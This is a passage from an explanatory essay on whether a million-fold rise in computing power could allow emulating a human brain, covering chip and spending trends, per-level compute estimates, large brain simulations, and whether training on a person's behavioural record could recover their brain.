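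Factories limit growth in the nearer term. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025 as packaging, which joins the parts of a chip together, and the fast memory beside the processor. New AI computing capacity has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after roughly six-fold growth in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant. The top laboratories' computing power has been growing faster than the world's total because they have been taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more directly on total production once they hold most of the chips.

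Money is the clearest limit. If total new capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, it would grow a million-fold in fifteen years. If chips keep improving by 49% a year, sustaining that rate would require spending to rise by 68% a year. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI, and fifteen years of such increases would bring it to about $2,400 trillion, some twenty times the current output of the world economy. Strain was visible by June 2026, when the capital spending of five large technology companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Borrowing and new investors can extend the trend by some years, but not long enough for spending to grow 2,400-fold.

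### How growth could continue

The case for continued growth is that engineers have changed methods before. When clock speeds stalled, they added cores and then accelerators, which are chips specialised for particular kinds of arithmetic. According to TOP500, more than half of the machines on its June 2026 list use accelerators.

Specialisation can make chips much faster. The GB300 has about 14 times as many transistors as the P100 but 200 times the performance. Much of the difference comes from circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers that make up AI models, and some comes from drawing more power. Chips that companies design for their own use can be cheaper still. Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.6 times as much performance per dollar as the average AI chip sold at the end of 2025, although Epoch AI warns that this figure excludes the profit margin an outside buyer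 would pay.

Using less precise numbers also helps. On a test that allows a mixture of precisions, El Capitan, the fastest American supercomputer, ran 9.6 times as fast as on the standard test, and mathematical corrections restored the answer to full accuracy. But these gains are limited. A designer can halve the length of a 64-bit number only six times before reaching a single bit, and can move a calculation from a general-purpose chip to a specialised one only once.

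Stacking transistors in layers offers more room for growth. Manufacturers of flash memory already build chips with more than 300 layers of storage cells. If further shrinking gave a hundred-fold gain in density, 10,000 layers of transistors would bring the total gain to a million-fold. Heat makes processors harder to stack than memory, because their transistors switch constantly while most memory cells sit idle at any moment, and heat from the middle layers has to escape through the others. Tall stacks of logic therefore depend on the same improvement in energy efficiency that the electricity supply makes necessary.

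Better algorithms reduce the number of operations a task needs without making the hardware faster. Splitting a signal of a million points into its frequencies takes about 10¹² steps by the direct method and about 2 × 10⁷ by the fast Fourier transform, which Cooley and Tukey published in 1965. This 50,000-fold reduction is equivalent to more than fifteen doublings of hardware speed, but it applies only to problems with the right structure. Nobody can put a growth rate on such discoveries, and a shortcut for training language models won't necessarily speed up a simulation of neurons.

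### When a million-fold gain might arrive

The dates below count from the end of 2026. Every range except the one in the last row assumes constant growth within the limits given.

| Quantity | Assumption | Million-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | Doubling every 2.1 to 2.9 years, with stacking taking over from shrinking | 2068–2083 |
| Computation per dollar | Growth of 36% to 66% a year | 2054–2071 |
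| Fastest supercomputer | Doubling every 17 months (the average since 1997) to 31 months (since 2020) | 2054–2078 |
| Training computation, trend unbroken | Growth of four-fold to six-fold a year, with budgets rising throughout | 2034–2036 |
| Training computation, budgets level off | Five-fold growth a year until the end of 2030, then only the gains in computation per dollar | 2045–2055 |

The dates in the 2030s are the least believable, since they require budgets to grow 47,000-fold. For training, it is more reasonable to assume that growth will slow after 2030, partly because Epoch AI thinks current trends can continue until then. Computing power for training would still grow a million-fold by around the middle of the century, because four more years at the present pace would multiply it by 625 before the slowdown.

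The rows for computation per dollar and the fastest supercomputer are more relevant to *running* an emulation. Their ranges fit the "some decades" in the argument's first step, so the forecast is plausible, though far from assured. The chip industry would have to sustain its recent pace for another 27 to 50 years, long after flat chips can shrink no further, and energy efficiency would have to improve by a factor of tens of thousands in that time. A thousand-fold gain needs half as many doublings and is much more likely.

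## How much computation a brain emulation needs

The argument's second step is that a million-fold gain in computing power would let a computer run a whole-brain emulation. Whether it would depends mostly on how much of the brain's detail the emulation has to track. A model that tracks the proteins inside neurons could easily need a hundred million times as much computation as one that tracks only whole neurons.

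### The cost of each level of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail for modeling a human brain. To estimate the computing speed a level requires, they multiplied the number of things in the model by the arithmetic operations needed to update each one and by the number of updates per second. To estimate memory, they multiplied the number of things by the bytes needed to store each one.

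The table covers the eight levels for which they gave a speed. Its last two columns show how long two machines would take to simulate one second of brain activity. One performs 10¹⁸ operations per second, roughly the speed of today's leading supercomputers, and the other is a million times faster. "Real time" means one second or less.

| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) | At 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | At 10²⁴ FLOP/s |
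|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Activity of groups of about 1,000 neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 | Real time | Real time |
| 4 | Single neurons that fire spikes, and their synapses | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | Real time | Real time |
| 5 | Electrical state of each neuron, divided into thousands of compartments | 10²² | 10,000 | 2.8 hours | Real time |
| 6 | 100 chemicals in each compartment | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ | 116 days | 10 seconds |
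| 7 | 1,000 proteins and other chemicals in each compartment | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ | 3 years | 100 seconds |
| 8 | 10 possible states for each protein | 10²⁷ | 10⁸ | 32 years | 17 minutes |
| 9 | 100 states or locations for each protein | 10³⁰ | 10⁹ | 32,000 years | 12 days |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁷ years | 300 billion years |

(The factors that Sandberg and Bostrom list for level 4 are 10¹⁵ synapses, 10 operations and 1,000 updates per second. They multiply to 10¹⁹, ten times the figure in their own table. With 10¹⁴ synapses, which is closer to NIH's count, the product is 10¹⁸.)

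Zanichelli and colleagues quote the roadmap's estimates as 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s for levels 3 to 9. At level 3, a program updates 10¹³ connections between groups of neurons 100 times a second, using one operation per update. At level 9, it updates 10²¹ chemical quantities a million times a second, using 1,000 operations per update. Of the fifteen orders of magnitude between these estimates, eight come from the number of things tracked, four from the frequency of updates and three from the work per update. The uncertainty is about which level of detail a faithful emulation needs, so knowing more about computers wouldn't narrow the range.

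A million-fold gain covers six of the fifteen orders of magnitude. A machine of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s can already run levels 3 and 4 in real time. After the gain it could also run level 5, but it would be ten times too slow for level 6.

That shortfall matters less than it may seem, because an emulation doesn't have to run in real time. A level-6 emulation of Jerry Rice would take ten hours to give an hour-long interview, which is slow but workable. At level 9 the same interview would take 114 years. Sandberg and Bostrom informally polled the experts at the 2007 workshop behind their roadmap on which level an emulation would need, and most answers fell between 4 and 6. If those experts were right, a million-fold gain would be about enough.

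The result also depends on the starting computer. Colossus 2 has a peak speed about 1,500 times that of a 10¹⁸ FLOP/s machine, though only on 16-bit numbers. A million times that peak would in theory be enough for level 8, but large brain simulations have used only one or two per cent of a supercomputer's peak speed.

Simulating Rice's body and surroundings would add very little computation. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a realistic body and several times that for an environment convincing to all the senses. Together, these are less than a thousandth of the computation a level-4 brain emulation needs.

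### From a mouse brain to a human one

Zanichelli and colleagues base their own estimates on two models of a neuron. The simpler is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a point neuron whose only changing quantity is the voltage across its membrane. The voltage drifts back towards a resting value between inputs and resets after each spike. Simulating this neuron takes between 4 and 40 operations per simulated millisecond.

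The more complex model divides the neuron into five connected compartments, so activity can differ between branches. In each compartment, the program calculates how ion channels open and close, using equations that Hodgkin and Huxley published in 1952. One compartment can take from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond. The synapses are also more realistic, and repeated use briefly weakens or strengthens them.

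For a mouse, these models need 0.3 million to 4 million FLOP/s per neuron and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory, synapses included. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, so the whole brain needs between

70 × 10⁶ × 0.3 × 10⁶ ≈ 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s

and

70 × 10⁶ × 4 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

with 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. A single Blackwell Ultra chip can do that much arithmetic, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. But the chip has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so the model would have to be spread over four to eight of them.

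The same calculation for a human brain of 86 billion neurons gives 2.6 × 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes (thousands of terabytes). On the TOP500 test, LineShine is more than six times as fast as the upper figure requires. The estimate rests on several assumptions:

- a human neuron costs as much to simulate as a mouse neuron, which means that it has about as many synapses;
- five compartments per neuron are enough, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom allowed about 10,000 at level 5;
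- the emulation can do without neuromodulation, long-term plasticity and glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells);
- 16-bit arithmetic is precise enough, and the chips run at full speed.

The estimate of computation per neuron also seems to assume an *event-driven* simulation, in which the computer does work at a synapse only when a spike arrives there. Simulations that run on a fixed clock typically update every synapse each 0.1 milliseconds. The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex that researchers have reconstructed has about 4,400 synapses for every neuron. Even at one operation per update, a fixed-clock simulation would therefore need 44 million operations per second for each neuron, eleven times the upper estimate.

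Most neurons are silent most of the time, so event-driven simulation reduces the computation needed, by a few orders of magnitude according to Zanichelli and colleagues. They also warn that Hodgkin–Huxley neurons are hard to adapt to this method because their state changes continuously, and that the saving shrinks when many neurons fire at once. Without event-driven simulation, a human brain's 10¹⁴ synapses would need at least 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and probably nearer 10¹⁹, because the lower figure assumes only one operation per update.

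Simulating a human brain with simplified neurons would thus take somewhere between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and the fastest existing machines fall within that range. These figures cover only the computation needed to run a finished model. Fitting the model to measurements from a brain could take much more, and Zanichelli and colleagues found too little evidence to estimate how much.

### Memory and the links between chips

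Memory was a tighter limit than arithmetic for the mouse brain, and the gap is wider for a human brain. At full speed, between 26 and 344 H100 chips could do the arithmetic for the human estimate above. But each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model would take between 16,000 and 32,000 of them.

This happens because a brain model has an enormous number of synapses and does very little computation for each. The computer must store at least a number or two for every synapse, even idle ones. When a neuron fires, the program looks up its few thousand targets, fetches their data from scattered places in memory and performs a few operations on each. The processor spends much of its time waiting for data. AI chips are designed mainly for multiplying large matrices, which is much more efficient because the chip can use each number many times after fetching it.

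The links between chips cause a similar problem. A human-sized model has to be spread over thousands of computers, called nodes, and a spike in one node may affect neurons in many others. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, measured the traffic between nodes in a simulation on LineShine. The average message was 357 bytes, but the links approach full speed only with packets of about 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. A message that short uses about 4% of a link's capacity. Each of the program's processes also had to send its spikes to an average of 19,000 others.

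Their remedy relies on the time a spike takes to travel down an axon in a real brain. Because of this delay, a simulated spike doesn't have to reach its targets at once, so the software can bundle it with others going the same way and still deliver it on time. This made the whole program between 1.6 and 3.6 times as fast as with standard communication methods.

Memory and the links between chips have improved more slowly than arithmetic, and better software can only partly make up for this. Zanichelli and colleagues cite figures showing that the peak speed of arithmetic has tripled every two years, while the speed at which memory delivers data has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of the links 1.4-fold. At those rates, arithmetic would become a million times faster in about 25 years, while memory would become about 370 times faster and the links about 70 times. Memory capacity has also lagged.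 El Capitan is 42,400 times as fast as Japan's Earth Simulator was in 2004, but has only 540 times the memory.

A simulation of simple neurons would therefore gain far less than a million-fold from a million-fold increase in FLOP/s. More detailed neurons might gain more. From level 4 to level 5 of the roadmap, the memory needed grows by only a quarter while the arithmetic grows 10,000-fold, so the processor does much more arithmetic on each number it fetches. But one analysis that Zanichelli and colleagues cite found that memory and links were the main bottlenecks for multi-compartment neurons too, especially when each neuron had many inputs.

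A lack of memory is also harder to work around than a lack of speed. An emulation on a slow processor runs slowly, but one that doesn't fit in memory has to keep fetching its state from disk, which can make it too slow to be useful.

### Matching a brain's abilities

Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives a much lower estimate. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%.

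Carlsmith compared several methods. One starts from the number of spikes that reach the brain's synapses each second, which he put at 10¹³ to 10¹⁵. Allowing 1 to 100 operations per spike gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Another scales up from programs that do the job of one part of the nervous system, such as the retina. A third uses Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so at body temperature it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If each operation in an equivalent computer corresponds to at least one erased bit in the brain, that figure is also a ceiling on the FLOP/s required.

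He asked what it takes to match the things a brain can do, such as understanding speech, planning a journey or proving a theorem. A program could do this by any method that works, without Jerry Rice's memories or anything resembling his neurons. An emulation is one way to match a brain's abilities, and possibly a very wasteful one, because it has to reproduce whatever mechanism evolution produced.

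Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ is the same as the roadmap's figure for level 3, but the two numbers measure different things, a distinction Carlsmith himself made. As an estimate of the computation needed to emulate Rice, his figure would be a thousand times too low if the emulation needed level 4, and ten million times too low if it needed level 5.

### A mouse cortex on Fugaku

The largest simulations provide a check on these estimates. In November 2025, Kuriyama and colleagues presented a simulation of an entire mouse cortex, the brain's outer layer, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Each neuron was a biophysical model with many compartments, far more detailed than a point neuron. Simulating one second of activity took up to 32 seconds on the supercomputer Fugaku. Feng and colleagues report that the simulation used 145,728 nodes, nearly the whole machine, and performed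 an estimated 7.31 petaflop/s. That is less than 2% of Fugaku's speed on the TOP500 test.

If the speed and the 32 seconds describe the same run, one simulated second took about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 26 billion operations per neuron. This is 6,500 times Zanichelli and colleagues' upper estimate for a five-compartment neuron, but much closer to the roughly 100 billion per neuron that the roadmap implies at level 5.

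If each neuron took the same amount of computation, a human brain would need about 2 × 10²¹ operations per second to run in real time. A machine that used its processors as inefficiently as Fugaku did would need a top speed of about 10²³ operations per second, about 60,000 times LineShine's. That is out of reach today, but a million-fold gain would be more than enough if memory and the links between processors also improved enough.

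The Allen Institute's *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations Is Changing How We Study the Brain* explains that the layout and properties of the model's neurons came from two of the institute's databases. The Allen Cell Types Database describes the shapes and electrical behaviour of sampled cells, and the Allen Connectivity Atlas shows which regions of the mouse brain send axons to which others. Both combine data from many animals, so the simulated cortex has a typical arrangement of neurons and doesn't copy the wiring of any one mouse.

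Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the project and co-wrote the State of Brain Emulation report, called the result "a technical milestone". He said it gave the team confidence that much larger models are achievable. The simulation produced activity in a cortex without a body, so there was no behaviour to compare with a mouse's. It also contained only about an eighth of a mouse brain's neurons.

### A human-sized cortex on JUPITER

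Early in 2026, the press reported plans for a much larger network on JUPITER, which is still Europe's most powerful supercomputer according to Forschungszentrum Jülich's *JUPITER Remains Among the Five Fastest Supercomputers*. Researchers led by the neurophysicist Markus Diesmann wanted to simulate 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. The human cortex has about that many neurons, which is less than a quarter of the brain's total, but Futurism's *Computer Brain* described the goal as a simulation at the scale of the entire human brain.

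The figures come from *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) and are extrapolated. The largest network the team ran had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses, on 1,024 graphics processors of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. The computing centre's rules did not allow a larger run. To test larger networks, the team had four processors each build the share of the network it would hold in a full run. This showed how much memory the network would occupy and how long it would take to set up, but it did not simulate any neural activity.

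The extrapolation to JUPITER looks reasonable. The Leonardo run had about 25 bytes of processor memory available per synapse. JUPITER has 23,536 chips with 96 gigabytes of fast memory each, according to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026). The total is 2.3 petabytes, enough for about 90 trillion synapses at 25 bytes each. But no report of the full run seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

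The Leonardo network was a benchmark with almost no anatomy. It had one population of neurons that excite other neurons and one of neurons that inhibit them. Each neuron received 11,250 randomly chosen connections and fired about eight times a second. Golosio and colleagues also ran a more realistic model of 32 vision-related areas in a macaque's cortex, with 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses. The model's activity resembled that of a lightly anaesthetised monkey at rest. The simulation ran about 15 times slower than real time on 32 older processors.

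### A human-sized brain on LineShine

Other teams have run networks with as many neurons as a human brain. Feng and colleagues cite the Digital Brain of 2024, which simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors. According to Golosio and colleagues, it did not store information about individual synapses.

In September 2026, Feng and colleagues reported a run with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 of LineShine's nodes. The program sustained 24.44 petaflop/s, about 1% of the machine's speed on the TOP500 test. The model needed at least 4,608 nodes to fit in memory. Those nodes have about 2.7 petabytes of memory in total, close to the upper end of the estimate based on the mouse.

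The team built the network in several steps:

1. They divided the brain into 19,968 small blocks and used a magnetic resonance scan to decide how many neurons each should have, in proportion to its grey matter.
2. A second kind of scan, which tracks how water diffuses along nerve fibres, gave the probability that a neuron in one block connects to a neuron in another.
3. Inside each block, they arranged leaky integrate-and-fire neurons in a standard circuit and added random background input.
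4. They drew the strength and the delay of every synapse at random from a bell-shaped distribution.

The model's synapses never change, so it can't learn. Feng and colleagues left learning out because biologists don't know enough about it to specify its rules for a whole brain.

They also developed a way to avoid storing the synapses. When a neuron fires, the program regenerates its connections with a random-number generator that always starts from the same seed for that neuron, so it produces the same connections each time. In a test on a small part of the model, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the original. But the method only works because the model's connections were random. A particular person's synapses can't be regenerated from a seed, so an emulation of Jerry Rice would have to store them.

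Feng and colleagues show a sample of the network's activity, the spikes of 5,638 neurons from the region that processes touch. The firing is steady and evenly spread in the version meant to represent a healthy brain, but more irregular and clustered in a version meant to represent epilepsy. A model that distinguishes these two conditions may well be useful for studying disease, but the network doesn't see, speak or move. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the output of such simulations doesn't yet match the signals that brain scanners record from people.

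By the minimum standard of Zanichelli and colleagues, this network has enough neurons, models them in enough detail, and simulates them on the timescale of spikes. But it lacks an accurate connectome and has little of a real brain's variety of cells. More processors would not fix either problem, because researchers have not yet measured the wiring and settings of a human brain.

The running claim is therefore already close to true if point neurons are enough. If an emulation needs the detailed electrical behaviour of every neuron, a million-fold gain would probably make the claim true. With the same gain, an emulation that includes chemistry at level 6 might be feasible at a fraction of real speed. If the states and positions of proteins matter, the emulation would probably still be too slow to be practical. A LineShine a million times faster could run Feng and colleagues' network in far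 greater detail, but the network's synapses would still have random strengths.

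## Whether behaviour alone can reveal the brain behind it

Nobody has measured all the synapses in a human brain, but people leave plenty of records of what they say and do. According to the training claim, these records can substitute for the missing measurements, because a learning program with enough computation will infer from them what is happening in the person's brain. Whether this could work, even in principle, depends on what training optimises and on how much information about the brain a record of behaviour contains.

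### What training by prediction optimises

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the training text, it gives every possible next token a probability. The *loss* at that point is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is zero if the model was certain of the right token, and it grows as the probability shrinks. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss.

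The average usually can't reach zero. Suppose a reporter asks Jerry Rice before every game whether he expects to play all of it. He says yes if his knee feels fine and no if it hurts, which is about half the time. If the record contains no clue about the knee, the best possible prediction is 50% yes and 50% no, which costs exactly one bit per answer. (A bit is the information in one evenly balanced yes-or-no answer.) A larger model can't do better, because nothing in the record separates the good days from the bad ones. In general,

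average loss = H + G

H is the entropy of the behaviour given the recorded context, meaning the uncertainty that remains for an ideal predictor. G is the penalty for the difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones. It is zero if they match and positive otherwise. Better training reduces G but not H, which falls only if the record includes more of what the behaviour depends on.

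Researchers have fitted curves to the way the loss falls as models grow. In the usual formula, which *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) takes as its starting point, the loss follows power laws in the size of the model and the amount of text:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A, B, α and β are positive constants that researchers estimate from measured losses. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite text. For an ideal training method, E equals the entropy H.

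Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes roughly 6ND operations. If the record is fixed, a developer with a million times more computation can't increase D, so the extra power has to go into a larger model or more passes through the same text. A larger model shrinks the A/N^α term of the loss towards zero but leaves E + B/D^β unchanged.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, estimated such a floor by experiment. They allowed themselves only 200 million tokens of web text. That is about 150 million words, or what an expert typist would produce in two hours a day over 28 years, so it is comparable to the fullest written record one person might leave. With standard methods, larger models eventually did worse, because they fitted the accidents of the training text. A much stronger penalty on large parameters cured this, and the loss then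 followed the curve

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

with N in billions. By this formula, a model with 300 million parameters has a loss of 3.60. Making it ten times larger removes 90% of the excess over 3.43, and making it a million times larger removes practically all of it. The remaining 3.43, in the natural-logarithm units usual for language models, is the uncertainty of a choice among about 31 equally likely tokens.

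Better methods can lower that floor, but not below the entropy. When Kim and colleagues averaged the predictions of many separately trained models, the estimated floor fell to 3.34, and retuning those models brought it to 3.27. They estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match their best combination of techniques, even with infinite computation. So extra computation can make up for some missing data. The exact values of the floors are extrapolated from fairly small models, and *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* warns that real learning curves bend away from a single power law.

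### The case that good prediction requires a model of the person

Suppose Rice's record never mentions his knee but shows that he skipped practice on Thursday and took the stairs slowly. A good predictor can infer from these clues that his knee probably hurts. To use the clues fully, it needs something inside it that keeps track of the knee.

Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well means that "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He included people in that reality, and thought that a model could deduce their thoughts, feelings and ideas from predicting what they write.

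This is the best argument for the training claim, and it is a strong one. Block's table of memorised answers would be impossibly large, so a model that copes with new questions has to compute its answers somehow. The most compact way to compute a person's answers may be to do what the person does. Suppose a bookkeeper adds figures in her head and forgets to carry the one when she is tired. A model could better reproduce her sums, including the mistakes, if it contained the same faulty procedure and some estimate of how tired she is.

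Behaviour can reveal more about the brain when it is recorded in a wider range of situations. Suppose the record also showed how Rice spoke after a concussion, under a light anaesthetic, on a drug that blocks one type of receptor, and while a surgeon stimulated one spot on his cortex. These events act directly on the brain, so a model that predicted all their effects would need to contain a good deal of information about what happens where in Rice's brain.

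Ordinary records contain almost nothing of this kind. Tracking whether the person's knee hurts helps a model predict interviews, but having a counterpart to each nerve fibre that carries the pain adds nothing. Sutskever's argument therefore gives a reason to expect a model to represent the causes of behaviour at whatever level of detail improves its predictions, whereas an emulation must represent them at the level of neurons or below.

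### Different programs with the same loss

The loss depends only on the probabilities a program outputs, so an emulation of Rice's brain and a program that works quite differently can have exactly the same loss. When they do, the program's design and the training procedure determine which one training produces. More computation lets the search cover more programs, but many of the additional ones will have that same loss too.

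When several programs fit the same behaviour, the usual choice is the simplest, but it may not have the right mechanism. The penalty on large parameters in Kim and colleagues' experiment is a mild version of this preference for simplicity. Anyone who records the lamp of the four-state counting box described earlier and looks for the simplest explanation will arrive at the two-state switch box. Evolution built brains by modifying older brains, so they probably aren't the simplest devices that could produce their behaviour.

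In *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011), the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered defining a person by the shortest program that outputs the person's behaviour. He pointed out that if the universe is deterministic and has a short description, this program may essentially be a description of the universe. It would include Rice's brain along with everything else, but finding it would reveal nothing about Rice in particular, and no computer anyone could build could run it.

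Neuroscientists face the same difficulty even with recordings from inside the brain, which are much better and more direct data than an interview. Zanichelli and colleagues report that different settings of a neuron model can produce similar outputs, so a good fit doesn't show which settings are biologically correct. They add that passive recordings of neural activity are often not enough to determine a model's settings.

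### Moore's theorem

Even the behaviour itself is hard to determine. In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward F. Moore considered machines with a finite number of internal states. An experimenter can press a machine's buttons and watch what it does but can't open it. Moore proved that for any such machine and any finite set of tests, another machine gives the same results on all of those tests but different results on some further test. The experimenter therefore can't identify an unknown machine from the outside without assuming something about it, such as a limit on how many states it has.

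The switch box's lamp is on after an odd number of presses. A decoy for that box has ten states, numbered 0 to 9, and a lamp that is on in the odd-numbered states. The decoy starts in state 0, and each press moves it up by one, except that a press in state 9 sends it to state 1.

| Number of presses | 0 | 1 | 2 | … | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch box | off | on | off | … | off | on | off | on |
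| Decoy box | off | on | off | … | off | on | on | off |

Every test of up to nine presses gives the same result for both boxes, and the tenth press reveals the decoy. Even a million presses cannot, in principle, rule out a decoy, because one with 1,000,001 states could match the other box on all of them.

Knowing the maximum number of states each box can have solves this problem. If neither box has more than n states and the two behave differently, some sequence of fewer than 2n presses will reveal the difference. With one button and ten states, that test takes a minute. With ten buttons, the experimenter also has to find the right sequence, and a decoy that behaves differently only after one particular series of twelve presses could require up to a trillion attempts.

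Brains are finite, so a limit on the length of test needed exists for them too, but it is far too large to be useful. If each of 10¹⁴ synapses can have any of 32 strengths, the synapses alone have 32 to the power 10¹⁴ possible combinations, a number with about 150 trillion digits. A test could need up to twice that many steps, far more than fit into a life. Moore's experimenter could also choose which buttons to press, whereas a developer who trains on a record has only the tests that the person's life happened to include.

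Moore's theorem implies that any confidence about untested situations must come partly from assumptions about what kind of thing is producing the behaviour. Scientists make such assumptions all the time when they infer general laws from finite evidence, because they assume that nature isn't full of systems that match every test so far and then behave differently. The theorem doesn't rule out such inferences, and it doesn't imply that an imitator will fail on new questions.

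### The bits in a lifetime of behaviour

A record containing n bits of information can distinguish at most 2ⁿ possibilities, just as twenty yes-or-no questions can single out one object among about a million. A record of a person's behaviour therefore cannot determine their brain if it contains fewer bits than are needed to specify that brain, however powerful the computer.

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that the strengths of the brain's synapses hold 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, based on 10¹⁴ synapses at 5 bits each. This total leaves out the wiring, which is taken as known. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* cites estimates of 5 to 10 bits per synapse for wiring and strength together, so including the wiring may not change the total much.

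Zheng and Meister estimate the information rate of behaviour, starting with an expert typist who types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. They find rates between about 5 and 50 bits per second for activities as different as playing Tetris, reading, and memorising a shuffled pack of cards.

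The table compares four records of one person with the 5 × 10¹⁴ bits. The last three assume 16 waking hours a day for 80 years.

| Record | Rate | Total bits | How many times too small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary writing | 1,000 words a day for 60 years | 1.1 × 10⁸ | 4.6 million |
| Typing without a break | 10 bits per second | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ | 30,000 |
| Talking without a break | 39 bits per second | 6.6 × 10¹⁰ | 7,600 |
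| All muscle movements | 10,000 bits per second | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 30 |

The rate for muscle movements comes from Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap. In *How many persons can there be*, Sandberg (2012) asked whether an agency with unlimited computing power could reconstruct someone from emails, life recordings and similar traces. He counted the ways of wiring 10¹¹ neurons with 10¹⁵ synapses and found that specifying one takes 23 petabits, or 2.3 × 10¹⁶ bits. Treating any two brains that share 90% of their connections as the same person lowered the total only to 20 petabits. At 10,000 bits per second, a person would need about 63,000 years to reveal that much.

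Sandberg's total is probably too high, since he let any neuron connect to any other, while real neurons connect mostly to partners within reach. His rates are also generous because, as he notes, seeing one of your verbal tics again adds very little information once an observer has noticed it.

The estimates of behaviour also have weaknesses. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls the figure of 10 bits per second contested. The figure counts only differences that matter to the task, so it ignores how hard a typist hits the keys. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) notes that all the existing estimates come from natural bodies performing fixed tasks. A hesitation or a tremor in the voice might reveal something about the brain that the words don't. At a million bits per second, a rate Sandberg also considered, a waking lifetime comes to 1.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, more than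 Zheng and Meister's total for the synapses. The count therefore rules out text and speech much more firmly than it rules out an extremely detailed recording of the whole body.

A more serious problem is that 5 × 10¹⁴ bits is what the synapses *could* store, which Zheng and Meister call a vast overestimate of what they do store. In their accounting, the genome supplies a brain with at most 6 × 10⁹ bits. The senses add at most 3 × 10¹⁰ bits of learning, even for someone who absorbs 10 bits per second day and night for a hundred years. Together that is less than 5 gigabytes, or about 4 × 10¹⁰ bits. The typist who never stops produces nearly half as much, so on these figures most of the shortfall disappears.

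But the accounting leaves out chance. Neurons wire themselves up in a partly random process, as Sandberg points out, and the random details take extra bits to describe because they came from neither the genes nor the senses. Some of them presumably affect what a person is like. The 5 gigabytes is also a compressed description. Expanding it into 10¹⁴ particular synapses would take a program that simulates how a brain grows and learns, starting from a genome and a hundred years of experience. Nobody knows the rules well enough to write that program, which would contain much of the missing neuroscience.

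### Recording only what makes a person different

Human brains are so alike that most of a description of one would fit any other. *How Complex Are Individual Differences?*, by the writer Gwern Branwen, asks how many bits it would take to turn a model of an average brain into a model of a particular person. If the number is small, scientists might need to map only one brain in depth, and could then model other people's brains using records that are easier to collect, such as genomes, diaries and emails.

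Several estimates of the difference are indeed small:

- The genome of one person differs from a reference genome by about 125 megabytes in one encoding, and perhaps by only a few megabytes in a better one. Sandberg's estimate is 20 megabytes.
- The psychologist Thomas Landauer tested how much people retained of texts and pictures, and in 1986 estimated that a person accumulates about 1.4 × 10⁹ bits of memory over 70 years, or 175 megabytes.
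- One estimate of everything a speaker knows about a language is 1.5 megabytes, much of which all its speakers share.

Adding the larger genome figure to Landauer's estimate gives 300 megabytes, or 2.4 × 10⁹ bits, which is about 1/200,000 of the raw capacity of the synapses. A laboratory can read the genome from a cheek swab. A person typing at 10 bits per second for two hours a day could record the rest in 53 years, so collecting all of this information is almost feasible, judged by the number of bits alone.

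People are also fairly predictable. Branwen cites a large review of twin studies in which genetic differences accounted for about half of the variation in the average trait and shared family environment for another 17%. He thinks much of the brain's fine detail is redundant, because patients typically recover well after surgeons remove or disconnect a whole cerebral hemisphere.

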